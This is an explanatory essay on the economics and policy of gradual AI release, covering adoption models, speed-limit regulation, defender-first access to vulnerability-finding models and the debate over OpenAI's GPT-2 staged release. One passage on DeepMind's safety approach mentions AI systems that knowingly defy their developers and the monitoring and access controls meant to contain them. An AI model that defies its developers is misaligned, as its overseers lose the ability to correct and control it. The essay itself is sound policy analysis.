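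That holds for an optimistic planner but not always for a pessimistic one. At *μ* = 0.3 with reversible adoption, the chance to learn from use adds 0.54 to the planner's payoff if *d* is 3 and only 0.27 if *d* is 2. In both cases the planner would adopt even without the chance to learn, and the information only limits the losses. But if *d* is 4, it adds 0.43, less than at 3. The planner then adopts only in order to learn and accepts an expected loss in the first period, which mitigation would reduce. At *μ* = 0.45, the planner refuses to adopt if the damage is 4 but adopts fully in order to learn if preparation has reduced it to 3.

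Withdrawing a technology is also easier if a replacement exists. Gans warns that by the time a harm appears, the dominant AI design may be so far ahead that no safer one can replace it. He compares this with nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactor designs and the industry then stayed with them. He therefore recommends public funding for designs that the market neglects.

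### A small trial that reveals more than its share

Under Gans's detection rule, a tenth of the use gives a tenth of the chance of finding a problem. This is about right for very rare harms. A pilot has a better chance than this of finding common harms, and a worse chance of finding harms that appear only when most people use the system.

The following variation on Gans's model, which is not in his paper, keeps his payoffs and changes one assumption, so that a pilot in 10% of the economy reveals for certain whether AI is harmful. The values are for *μ* = 0.3.

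| First-period choice | Value if reversible | Value if irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| No adoption | 0 | 0 |
| 10% pilot under Gans's detection rule | −0.02 | −0.04 |
| 10% pilot that reveals everything | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Full adoption | 0.43 | −0.38 |

The fully informative pilot has an expected loss of 0.02 in the first period, a tenth of the loss from full adoption, and leads to the same discounted gain of 0.63 in the second. If the planner can't withdraw it, there is a 30% chance of a net loss of 0.3 in the second period, which lowers the expected value by another 0.08. Permanent adoption across the whole economy has a large expected loss because the planner can no longer change the decision by the time it learns anything.

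The pilot can be worth running even if it might miss a harmful system. In the reversible case, it beats doing nothing if it has at least a 25% chance of exposing a harmful system, and it beats full adoption if that chance is at least 78%. In the irreversible case, it needs about a 27% chance to beat doing nothing, and full adoption is no longer a serious alternative.

An optimistic planner may still prefer a wide release. At *μ* = 0.2 full adoption is profitable from the start, so a pilot gives up benefits for information that full adoption would also provide. If adoption is reversible, full adoption is worth 0.92 and the informative pilot 0.74. If adoption is irreversible, full adoption is worth 0.38 and the pilot 0.69. Dependent learning is thus a reason to make some use of a technology, but whether it justifies full adoption depends on how much a small trial can show, how optimistic the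 planner is and how reversible adoption is.

Gans's policy advice is closer to this variation than to the all-or-nothing result in his model. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) rejects the choice between AI and no AI, and calls for more small-scale experiments to find harms while people can still limit the damage. He also wants institutions and infrastructure that make adoption easier to reverse. In the two-period model with reversible adoption, an experiment in a tenth of the economy would be worse than none. It becomes worthwhile if small trials reveal more information than is proportional to their size, or if there are more than two periods. Gans mentions the second possibility in the paper, where he suggests that a pessimistic planner might start with low adoption and expand it after several rounds without bad news.

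### Noticing harm and acting on it

In the model, full adoption is certain to expose a harmful system within one period, and the planner then withdraws it immediately. Real governments have neither guarantee. A government may take years to notice that AI is weakening pupils' writing, and longer to respond.

Both kinds of failure have the same effect on the payoffs, because a harm that a government notices and tolerates does as much damage as one it has missed. At *μ* = 0.3 with reversible adoption, full adoption is worthwhile only if there is at least a 47% chance that the government will both notice the harm and act on it in time. A 70% chance of noticing, followed by a 65% chance of acting, falls just short. (The product is about 46%.)

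The model has no false alarms either. A real government might see test scores fall after schools adopt AI and withdraw a harmless system when something else caused the drop. If a harmless system had a 20% chance of being withdrawn this way, the value of full adoption would fall from 0.43 to 0.30.

The model's assumption that withdrawing a harmful system ends the harm matters more. Workers who lost their careers in the first period may still be without them in the second. If all the first-period damage continued for another period after withdrawal, full adoption at *μ* = 0.3 would go from a gain of 0.43 to a loss of 0.65. The fully informative pilot would still be worth 0.50, because it exposes only a tenth of the economy.

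The damage is also limited to a known amount, *d*, in each period. If *d* were 400 instead of 4, full adoption would be worthwhile only if the probability of harm were below about 0.5%. An irrecoverable disaster would leave no second period in which to use the lesson. Gans concentrates on job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and associates catastrophic risk mainly with a future artificial general intelligence. He also leaves out the concentration of economic and political power, and doubts that learning about a technology can do much to correct it.

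Finally, the model has only one decision-maker, who counts every benefit and every harm. In reality there are many governments, and each can let others go first and learn from their mistakes. Gans notes that this usually leads to too little learning, because a country that runs an experiment bears the risks but shares the results with everyone. He also leaves out the companies that develop and adopt AI, whose interests may differ from the decision-maker's.

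## Models in which firms set the pace and regulators know less

The company that develops an AI system usually decides when to release it, knows more about it than any regulator, and takes a larger share of the gains than of the losses. Compared with what society would want, the company is too eager to release because it never compensates some of the people a release can harm, but also too reluctant because rivals and the public can learn from a release without paying for it.

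### Too much experimentation or too little

Suppose a release would earn a company $3 million, do $5 million of harm to outsiders on average and give outsiders information worth $4 million. Society gains $2 million, and the company goes ahead because it earns $3 million. If the information is worth only $1 million, society loses $1 million, but the company still goes ahead. Now suppose the release would lose the company $3 million, do $1 million of harm and give outsiders information worth $6 million. Society would gain $2 million, but the company has no reason to release. Companies therefore tend to release too much when the harm to outsiders exceeds the value of what outsiders learn, and too little when the information is worth more than the harm.

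Making companies pay for harm helps only when they are too eager to release. In the example, liability would rightly stop the release when the information is worth $1 million, but it would also stop a release that would benefit society when the information is worth $4 million. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022) similarly favor using liability to discourage excessive experimentation when an activity brings small benefits to others, and shielding companies from it when those benefits are large.

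Economists study the reluctance to experiment under the name "strategic experimentation". In *Strategic Experimentation*, Bolton and Harris (1999) showed that when players can learn from each other's trials, each is tempted to leave the trials to someone else. They also found a weaker opposing incentive, in which a player may experiment more now to benefit sooner from others' experiments.

Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, give the example of health authorities that can prescribe an old drug or try a new one, and that see all of each other's results. The new drug is either better than the old one or useless, and the first success proves that it is better. If *N* authorities cooperate, they should give up on the new drug when the probability that it is good falls to

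*rs*/[(*r* + *Nλ*)(*g* − *s*) + *rs*]

Here *s* is the value of the old drug, *g* the value of the new one if it is good, *r* the discount rate and *λ* the rate at which one authority's trials of a good drug succeed. Suppose a good new drug is worth twice as much as the old one, the discount rate is 5%, and one authority testing a good drug would wait ten years on average for a first success. A single authority should give up when the probability that the drug is good falls to 25%, and five cooperating authorities should give up at about 8%. But if each of the five considers only its own patients, they give up at 25%, just as a single authority would. Starting from even odds, they would abandon a good drug one time in three, compared with one time in eleven if they cooperated.

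People also delay decisions they can't reverse because they gain by watching others decide first, so everyone may wait too long, according to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021). But people can free-ride only if they see each other's results. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025), two players see each other's choices but not the results. They never experiment too little and may experiment too much.

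Commercial AI releases look mostly like the over-eager case, because the company earns money from the release, much of the harm falls on outsiders, and the company keeps its usage records private. A three-year trial of AI tutors with published results and no revenue is closer to the drug example. In such cases, both companies and governments have a reason to let someone else go first.

### Testing on a small group before release

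*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models an over-eager company. The company chooses how far its new system goes beyond existing ones, and the further it goes, the less anyone knows about the harm the system could do. It can release the system to everyone at once or begin with a beta test on a small group. In the main version of the model, testing on a tiny group reveals as much as testing on the whole population would, so the test does almost no harm. Some doubt remains after the test because some consequences take longer to appear.

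Suppose there are nine households and one company. Each household that uses the system gains 10, which the company captures in the price. Each user also imposes some harm on all ten parties, including the company. The company releases the system untested unless it expects each user to cause it more than 10 in harm. Counting the harm to all ten parties, a test is better for society once the expected harm to each exceeds 1.

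| Expected harm to each party, per user | What the company does | What society would want |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Releases to everyone | Release to everyone |
| 1 to 10 | Releases to everyone | A test first |
| Above 10 | Tests first | A test first |

The same limits apply after the results are known, so between 1 and 10 the company keeps selling a system that society would withdraw. The range of disagreement widens with more households because the company's share of the total harm shrinks. It widens further if users overlook harm to themselves, as they might with a compulsive app, because they then pay more than the system is worth to them.

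A planner who is cautious about releasing AI can still support ambitious research. Being able to test a system and withdraw it makes an ambitious design less risky, and Guerreiro and colleagues show that a planner with this ability may choose a more advanced system than the company would.

If the company had to pay for all the harm it caused, its incentives would match society's, but companies can go bankrupt. Suppose a system would bring in $10 million but has a 20% chance of doing $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $20 million, so the system should not be released. A company that can lose no more than its revenue expects to pay only $2 million, so it releases the system. Charging it the expected $20 million in advance would stop the release, but only if the regulator knows the right probability. The company may also sincerely believe the danger is smaller. A regulator could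 correct for this by charging optimistic companies more, but then every company would claim to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore favour a rule like the one for new medicines. The regulator requires a test when the expected harm is high enough, then approves or refuses the system. But the company still decides what to build, and it may build something riskier than society would choose because it knows the regulator will approve any system that does more good than harm. The regulator could threaten to refuse everything except the ideal design, but it would not carry out the threat once a useful system existed. Regulators would also need expertise that they mostly lack. The paper cites a count of 81 large AI models, of which industry alone had built 71 and governments two.

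An extension of the model drops the assumption that a tiny test is as good as a large one. If small tests reveal a lot for their size, the company always runs one. If they reveal little, it tests either nobody or just enough people to be certain, similar to the all-or-nothing choice in Gans's model.

### A quota for a company that learns in private

In that model, everyone sees the test results. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, assume instead that a company learns privately as it develops a technology, and that the regulator does not know what the company will learn or how fast. For each possible policy, they work out which way of learning would leave society worst off, then choose the policy whose worst outcome is the least bad.

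The most dangerous company is one that always remains slightly too hopeful. Suppose a company gains 1 from the next step if the technology is safe and loses 2 if it is harmful, while society gains 1 or loses 8. The company continues as long as it thinks the technology is at least 67% likely to be safe, but society would want it to continue only at 89% or higher. If every new result leaves the company at about 70%, it never stops. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this "weak optimism". It arises naturally when the harm would be a rare disaster, because each year without one is mildly encouraging. A tax proportional to the amount of development can fail badly against such a company, with no upper limit on society's loss.

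A hard quota stops the company regardless of what it believes. Below the quota, the best policy charges a fixed entry fee but doesn't tax further development, so the company responds fully to bad news. Since the company is more eager to continue than society is, any news that persuades it to stop would persuade society too. Koh and Sanguanmoo call this a regulatory sandbox, but it limits how far a company can take a technology, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman's sandbox determined which sectors could use one. The regulator can move the limit as it learns more.

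### A speed limit for learning by doing and by waiting

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing with learning by waiting. What people know depends on the date and on the technology's level, meaning how far the company has developed or deployed it. A higher level or a later date never reduces what they know. People can learn different things from a big release this year and a small one next year, and neither has to be more informative. Some side effects appear only when many people have used a system for a long time, so even someone who had seen both releases might miss them.

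The company can raise the level or hold it, but never lower it. It knows everything the regulator knows and perhaps more. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it bears only part of the harm or receives a disproportionate share of the gains.

An adaptive speed limit caps the level in each period. The company may go up to the cap without charge, but no further. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The cap never falls, since nobody can scale the technology back, but the evidence determines how much it rises.

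In the following three-year example, which is not from the paper, a company can hold back a system, run a pilot or release it to everyone. The table gives the value to society in millions of dollars a year.

| | If the system is safe | If it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 1 | −1 |
| Full release | 10 | −40 |

At the start, the system has a 70% chance of being safe. If it is harmful, a pilot has a 50% chance of revealing this in time for the second-year decision. Outside research has a separate 50% chance of revealing it in time for the third-year decision, however widely the company has released the system. Ignoring discounting, a regulator in full control has these main plans to choose from.

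| Plan | Expected total, $ million |
|---|---|
| Full release at once | −15 |
| Pilot for one year, then full release if no harm has appeared | 2.1 |
| Pilot for two years, then full release if no harm has appeared | 4.6 |
| Pilot for all three years | 1.2 |

In the best plan, the pilot is worth $0.4 million in each of the first two years. In the third year, there is a 70% chance that the system is safe and earns $10 million, a 7.5% chance that a harmful system has passed both checks and costs $40 million, and a 22.5% chance that a system known to be harmful is stuck in its pilot and costs $1 million. The third year is therefore worth about $3.8 million.

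Under this plan, the speed limit allows only the pilot for two years, then permits full release unless someone has found harm. If no one finds harm in the first year, a full release would be worth more in the second year than another year of the pilot. The limit stays in place anyway, because an early release would make the next year's research useless.

Now suppose the company values the benefits as society does but counts only a quarter of the harm. Without a limit, it expects $12 million from releasing the system to everyone immediately and $11.6 million from waiting a year for the pilot's results. So it releases immediately, and society can expect to lose $15 million.

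Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no policy has a better worst-case guarantee than the adaptive speed limit. If the company knows nothing beyond the public evidence, the regulator can do no better than to run the technology itself, which is worth $4.6 million here, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The speed limit guarantees this amount because society gets exactly $4.6 million if the company goes up to the cap every year, and the company stops short only when it has private bad news or wants to wait for more information. Any reason strong enough to hold back such an eager company is also strong enough for society to hold back. For example, if the company privately discovers by the third year whether the system is harmful, it will keep a harmful one in the pilot to avoid its quarter of the damage. Society's expected gain then rises to $7.5 million.

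### Why the regulator would keep to the limit

A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never has a reason to abandon it. This means that, whatever the company has done so far, no other policy for the remaining periods would do at least as well against every possible company and better against some. The threat to refuse every design except the ideal one is not time-consistent. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with the best guarantee against both unknown information and unknown preferences.

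To see the reasoning, suppose the regulator in the example keeps the same caps but charges $8 million for a full release in the third year. With clean public evidence and no private information, the company would gain about $7.2 million from expanding, before the charge, so it stays with the pilot. Society then gets $1.2 million instead of $4.6 million, and the guarantee no longer holds. A smaller charge could have the same effect on a company with less to gain, and the regulator does not know how much is at stake for the company.

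Suppose instead that the regulator promises a $2 million bonus for a full release. The guarantee still holds, because the company can't go beyond the cap. But a company that privately puts the chance of harm at 55% would now expand instead of staying with the pilot, at an expected cost to society of $17.5 million. When the third year arrives, the regulator would do better to break its promise. If charges undermine the guarantee and regulators cancel bonuses, the only remaining option is to let the company move freely up to the cap.

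An adaptive speed limit does not require the regulator to promise that it won't review its decision, which matters because governments change their minds. Some regulators do better if they make such a promise. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, work out when a regulator should do so for activities that are costly to undo and whose effect on others becomes clear only after they begin.

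Slowing down can also allow time to make a technology safer, for instance through safety research or new laws. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model so that a harmful technology can become safe over time, but more slowly if it is already widely used. Both theorems still hold, with a cap that accounts for this extra benefit of waiting.

The theorems do not determine how cautious a regulator should be. If the regulator in the example initially believed the system was 95% likely to be safe, the best cap would allow a full release at once. The regulator also has to be able to measure the level and enforce the cap. Since a cap can only hold companies back, it cannot stop free-riding by companies that are reluctant to experiment. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should set them. They think the pause proposed in 2023 was, in hindsight, premature, because stronger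 systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling them up.

### Giving defenders a model first

A speed limit controls how far a release goes, but a developer can also choose who gets a system first. The order matters most for models that find software flaws, since the same model helps defenders repair a flaw and attackers exploit it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) compares releasing such a model to everyone at once, giving it to defenders some weeks before everyone else, and withholding it from both sides.

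In the model, defenders have to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw, or work backwards to it from a published patch, and write an exploit. Each step has some chance of succeeding in any week, and a better AI model raises that chance.

Nobody has measured these chances directly, so Landolt and colleagues calibrated their model with estimates from GPT-5.1, which they had play five security experts. Each simulated expert read benchmark results and estimated the weekly chances for five AI models. For Claude Opus 4.6, the panel's average was 14% for writing an exploit and 24% for writing a patch. For its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, the averages were 26% and 31%, so attackers gained more than defenders.

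For a single flaw, and leaving aside attacks copied from the patch, the panel's averages imply the following times.

| Who has Mythos Preview (the rest have Opus 4.6) | Attackers' average time to a working exploit | Defenders' average time to a shipped patch |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Everybody | 7 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Defenders only | 12 weeks | 10 weeks |

Progress that both sides share therefore does little for defenders. When everyone moves from GPT-4o, the oldest of the five models, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34, but defenders' losses hardly change, from 13.8 to 13.2. A loss of 1 equals the damage from a week of attacks on a completely unpatched flaw. If attackers have to stay with Opus 4.6, the losses fall to 9.5. In simulations that varied the panel's estimates, giving defenders the model first was the best policy in 80%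 to 95% of cases, depending on the pair of successive models.

In the economic model, the best head start for defenders with Mythos Preview is 24 weeks if there are two flaws to fix. That number is less reliable than the ranking of policies because it depends on the cost of delay, which Landolt and colleagues could not measure. They picked a value from the range in which a limited head start is best. They also assume that the laboratory counts the defenders' losses in full, whereas a real one might care more about lost sales and open its AI model too soon. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, and Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before any public release.

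### When attackers can find a substitute

A head start protects defenders only while attackers lack an equally good model. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, considers attackers who can steal a model, copy it by training on its answers or use a competitor's. If they can, withholding a model may delay ordinary defenders, such as volunteers who maintain free software, more than a well-funded attacker.

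Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers need 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute for the model and defenders need 1.43 years. On those figures, 61% of attackers and 50% of defenders would have a substitute after a year. Releasing the model's weights at once would therefore add access for the other half of the defenders but only the other 39% of the attackers. It would also give access to casual criminals, who would otherwise have almost no way to get such a model, and nobody could recall the weights.

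A head start works if the chosen defenders put their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. The probability of that is

*m*/(*m* + *a*) × [1 − exp(−(*m* + *a*)*T*)]

where *T* is the length of the head start in years, *m* the rate at which defenders finish their work and *a* the rate at which attackers find substitutes. If defenders take five months on average, which is Commey's assumption, a one-year head start has a 70% chance of working. It may well be lower. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier in its cyber tests. If attackers could find a substitute in five and a half months on average, the chance would fall to 53%. (A lag between release dates is only a rough guide to how long an attacker needs.) With slow defenders, who take two years,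 and attackers who need three months, it is 11%.

Commey then compares four policies, first with one set of assumed inputs and then with 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. All the welfare values are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Welfare with the first set of inputs | Share of the 2,048 combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.07 | 31% |
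| Open weights with safeguards at once | −1.11 | 44% |
| Access controlled by the developer | −1.46 | 18% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions at once | −1.96 | 7% |

Safeguards help even though experts can remove them, because they still deter casual attackers. The expected amount of casual misuse is one of the most important inputs. Controlled access is best in under 3% of the input combinations with the least casual misuse and in 38% of those with the most.

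Commey chose the ranges of the inputs for illustration, so these percentages are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 32% of combinations with wider ranges and in 8% with narrower ones. The best head start with the first set of inputs is 1.72 years, but the calculation allowed no more than two, and Commey warns against reading the figure as a recommendation. The exercise does establish that a developer cannot justify withholding or publishing a model by its capabilities alone. The developer also has to know how quickly each group could get something similar and how quickly defenders would use it.

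Developers have commercial reasons to prefer one release policy over another. Controlled access brings in subscriptions and customer data even when it does not improve security, so a laboratory may withhold a model's weights even if publishing them would help defenders more than attackers. Publishing the weights can attract users, set a technical standard and undercut a competitor's product, while misuse harms other people.

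## The developers' case for gradual release

OpenAI's argument for gradual release grew out of its decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2, a language model that could write a page or more of coherent text. When OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019, it published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full one to write fake news, impersonate others and automate abuse and spam. It explained this decision in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), calling it an experiment and admitting that it was not sure the decision was right.

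In May 2019 OpenAI published a larger version of GPT-2 and began to speak of a "staged release", in which it would publish a family of models one at a time so that people could assess each before the next came out. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists the sizes and dates.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at the time |
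|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The full model could make deception and abuse cheaper |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | In one survey group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles |
| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse, and text only slightly more convincing than the previous model's |

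OpenAI published the weights each time, so it could not take back any of these models and could only decide whether to release the next size. In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan.

During those nine months of deliberate waiting, OpenAI learned about GPT-2 mostly through research rather than public use. It listed five findings in November. Outside partners had found that readers believed the model's text and that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, while OpenAI's own staff had studied bias and ways of detecting machine-written text. All of this work could be done with private access. Only the remaining finding, the lack of visible misuse, required the public to have a model.

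OpenAI could not have held back GPT-2 much longer. By August, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and by November others had published larger ones. A leak can also cut a staged release short. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on hosted servers before publishing the weights, but Solaiman recounts that someone leaked them 12 days later.

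### From one model to a general policy

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI extended the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company wanted to release successively more powerful systems and gain experience with each. It wrote that planning without that experience was very hard because most expert predictions had been wrong so far. It also argued that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes were relatively low. OpenAI said it would change its plans significantly if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for example because releases were speeding up an unsafe race.

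Two years later, in *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI added a theory of how AI progresses. The company used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, developers could only practice for the leap by treating weak systems more cautiously than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI now sees AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so it argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

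In 2026, Sam Altman put more weight on what society learns than on what the developer learns. At a summit in India on 19 February, he said that society has to use each new level of AI and have time to understand it before deciding how to proceed. He also said that sharing control "means accepting that some things are going to go wrong" in order to avoid one enormous failure, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*. In April, Altman (2026) added in *Our principles* that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy. He expects periods when developers and governments will have to solve serious problems together before going further.

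OpenAI's case combines four claims: testing cannot predict what happens in real use, institutions need time to adapt, many small steps are safer than one large one, and mistakes do less harm while systems are weak. Each claim could be true without the others, and other developers weigh them differently.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic agrees that nobody can make AI safe through theory alone. But in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company says its evidence comes mostly from training and evaluating models. It argues that researchers need access to the most advanced systems because some dangers and some safety methods appear only in large models. This argument supports building such systems but does not require releasing them. Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company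 began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Google DeepMind also relies on gradual progress. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large jumps if developers increase computing power and research effort gradually. Gradual progress lets the company test its safety methods on each generation of models and find mistaken assumptions as they appear. But for harms that could significantly damage humanity, the researchers rule out waiting to observe the harm in the real world before deciding how to prevent it. They recommend staged deployment mainly for honest mistakes, such as an AI that overloads a power line because it does not know the line needs repair. For deliberate misuse and systems that knowingly defy their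 developers, they rely on measures such as testing for dangerous capabilities, restricting access and monitoring.

OpenAI also tests models before release rather than simply waiting for harm. The companies differ in how much they expect to learn from public use. If progress is continuous, a developer can learn step by step inside its own laboratory. Continuous progress is therefore a reason to release each step only if laboratory testing misses something important.

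### Testing cannot foresee real use

The argument for gradual release holds only if important harms depend on how the public uses a system and someone notices those harms after release. It is not enough that no laboratory can foresee everything. The argument fails if further testing, or a trial with a few customers, could find the same problems. A developer could check this by listing the problems it expects before a release and comparing the list with the problems that occur.

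Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2 and later moved to Anthropic, offers some support for the case for gradual release. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes Clark's judgement that forecasts based on a good understanding of the technology eventually come true, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting timing, scale and severity. On that view, a laboratory can identify a type of harm, but its size becomes clear only through use. Deployed systems have also produced some unexpected types of harm.

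Even if the claim is true, it implies that the public will encounter harms that nobody has prepared for. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from AI, raised this objection to OpenAI's 2025 document. He said that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully mitigated them, and called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public" that no other industry could get away with (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

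The best reply is that a developer who had to mitigate every harm fully would never release anything. Even drug regulators keep finding side effects after they approve a drug. But a drug company needs an independent regulator's approval before it sells a drug, and the patients in its trials consent. Somebody who loses their savings to a scam written by a chatbot never agreed to take part. The reply therefore works best for mild or repairable harms to users, and much less well for harms to strangers.

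### Institutions need time to adapt

The claim that society needs time to adapt can support waiting as easily as releasing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) reports that OpenAI held GPT-2 back in 2019 to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. In 2023, the company gave society's need for time as a reason to release. That need favours release only if institutions have to use a system to adapt to it, rather than just know that it is coming.

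Some people can begin adapting to an AI system when it is announced, before it is released. According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, OpenAI's decision to delay GPT-2 set off a debate among AI researchers about what they should publish. That debate began while the full model was still private. Ordinary users may adapt only after release. A teacher who has read about essay-writing software, for example, may change nothing until pupils start handing in essays it wrote.

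The claim also holds only if the gaps between releases are long enough. Solaiman says substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months and sometimes years. GPT-2's staged release took nine months, but in 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra within two months of holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. A school board that takes two years to change its exams would be responding to a model its pupils no longer used.

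Continuous progress doesn't solve this problem. Shah and colleagues explicitly avoid assuming any limit on the speed of progress in calendar time, since AI may speed up AI research. Capabilities could pass through every intermediate level too quickly for a legislature to keep up. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that AGI could arrive within four years, or sooner. The claim that gradual release helps institutions adapt would be wrong if they failed to use the intervals between releases, or if they would have adapted just as well to a demonstration without a release.

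### Small steps are safer than one large one

Suppose AI systems become dangerous at some unknown level between 0 and 10, with every point equally likely. A developer who goes straight to level 10 overshoots that threshold by 5 levels on average, while one who climbs one level at a time and stops at the first sign of danger overshoots it by half a level. Small steps still cross the threshold, but they help if going slightly past it does limited damage and someone notices before the next step.

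Gradual releases would not help if danger appeared all at once. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, supports iterative deployment for now but thinks OpenAI assumes far too much continuity. Mowshowitz counts several past models as plausible jumps, including GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1, and expects that the most important jumps are still to come. When one happens, existing safeguards may stop working just as failures become more dangerous.

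Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's systems may differ greatly from their predecessors. GPT-2 suited the method unusually well because OpenAI released four sizes of one design in stages and had already built the largest, so it could study that model while the public had only the smallest. A company that releases this year's model to learn how to build next year's can't study the later model in advance. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that insights from earlier models, or from different training methods, are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

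OpenAI's best answer to Trager is that a developer can limit exposure to a model even when its capabilities are a big advance. The 2025 document allows for releasing a risky model only to trusted users or in constrained settings, or releasing tools the model has developed instead of the model itself. Many people now call this "staged release". The online essay *Staged release* notes that the term meant publishing a weaker model first in GPT-2's day, but that it usually means starting with fewer users or features when users reach a model through the developer's servers. The essay argues that there is little need to release small advances gradually until models approach dangerous capabilities, and more need if a developer's testing and monitoring are poor.

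The answer is good but incomplete, because a release to a few trusted users, like most pilots, can easily miss rare harms and the effects of mass use.

### Mistakes are cheaper while systems are weak

A chatbot that can only write clumsy spam does less damage when misused than one that can hack a bank. The case for gradual release also depends on lessons from the weaker system carrying over to the stronger one, and on the weaker system's release not making the stronger one arrive much sooner.

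ChatGPT may have violated the second premise. Mowshowitz describes its 2022 release as a starting gun that greatly increased interest in AI and spending on it, and gave OpenAI far more capital. If the release brought dangerous systems forward by several years, society lost those years of preparation, even if the chatbot itself did little harm. The claim would be refuted if early releases had sped up AI development more than they sped up safety work. That is hard to establish because nobody can observe how AI would have developed without ChatGPT.

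The claim also weakens as AI becomes more capable, because developers cannot keep citing low stakes with each new generation of systems. In 2023, OpenAI was already promising more caution as its systems approached AGI. Anthropic raises a further difficulty with the first premise. It warns that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. In that case, the minor mistakes of the early years would give little warning of a serious one later.

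### The dispute over GPT-2

In its 2025 document, OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution" and attributed that caution to the old belief in a sudden leap to AGI. An earlier wording, which Mowshowitz quotes, called the level of caution "disproportionate". Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He said the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had published the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. He also said none of this was based on expecting a sudden leap.

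The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. Solaiman and colleagues describe using findings from smaller models to decide what to do with larger ones, which is iterative deployment, though they don't call it that. Their reasons concern misuse of GPT-2 itself, not a leap to AGI. But the plan was less clear at the start. In February, OpenAI said only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months, and MIT Technology Review described the staged release announced in May as a revision of OpenAI's stance. OpenAI is also right that the release was partly a rehearsal. In November 2019, it wrote that although larger models were already public, it had kept to its schedule to give future developers a test case.

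Brundage accepted that, in hindsight, an immediate release would probably have been fine, but he asked what evidence had shown this beforehand, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI's ex-policy lead criticizes the company for 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (2025).

A harmless outcome is weak evidence against his view. Suppose that in February 2019 two equally credible experts disagreed, with one putting the chance of serious misuse at 10% and the other at 1%. Suppose also that misuse would do 50 times as much harm as a delay, and that the delay would prevent it. Delay is then worthwhile if the chance of misuse is above 2%, and the experts' average is 5.5%. If the company then releases the model and nothing happens, the probability that the first expert was right falls only from 50% to 48%, because the first thought this outcome 90% likely and the second 99% likely. The average estimate falls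 to 5.3%, so delaying the next similar model would still be worthwhile. Twenty harmless releases would be much stronger evidence, lowering the probability that the first expert was right to about 13%.

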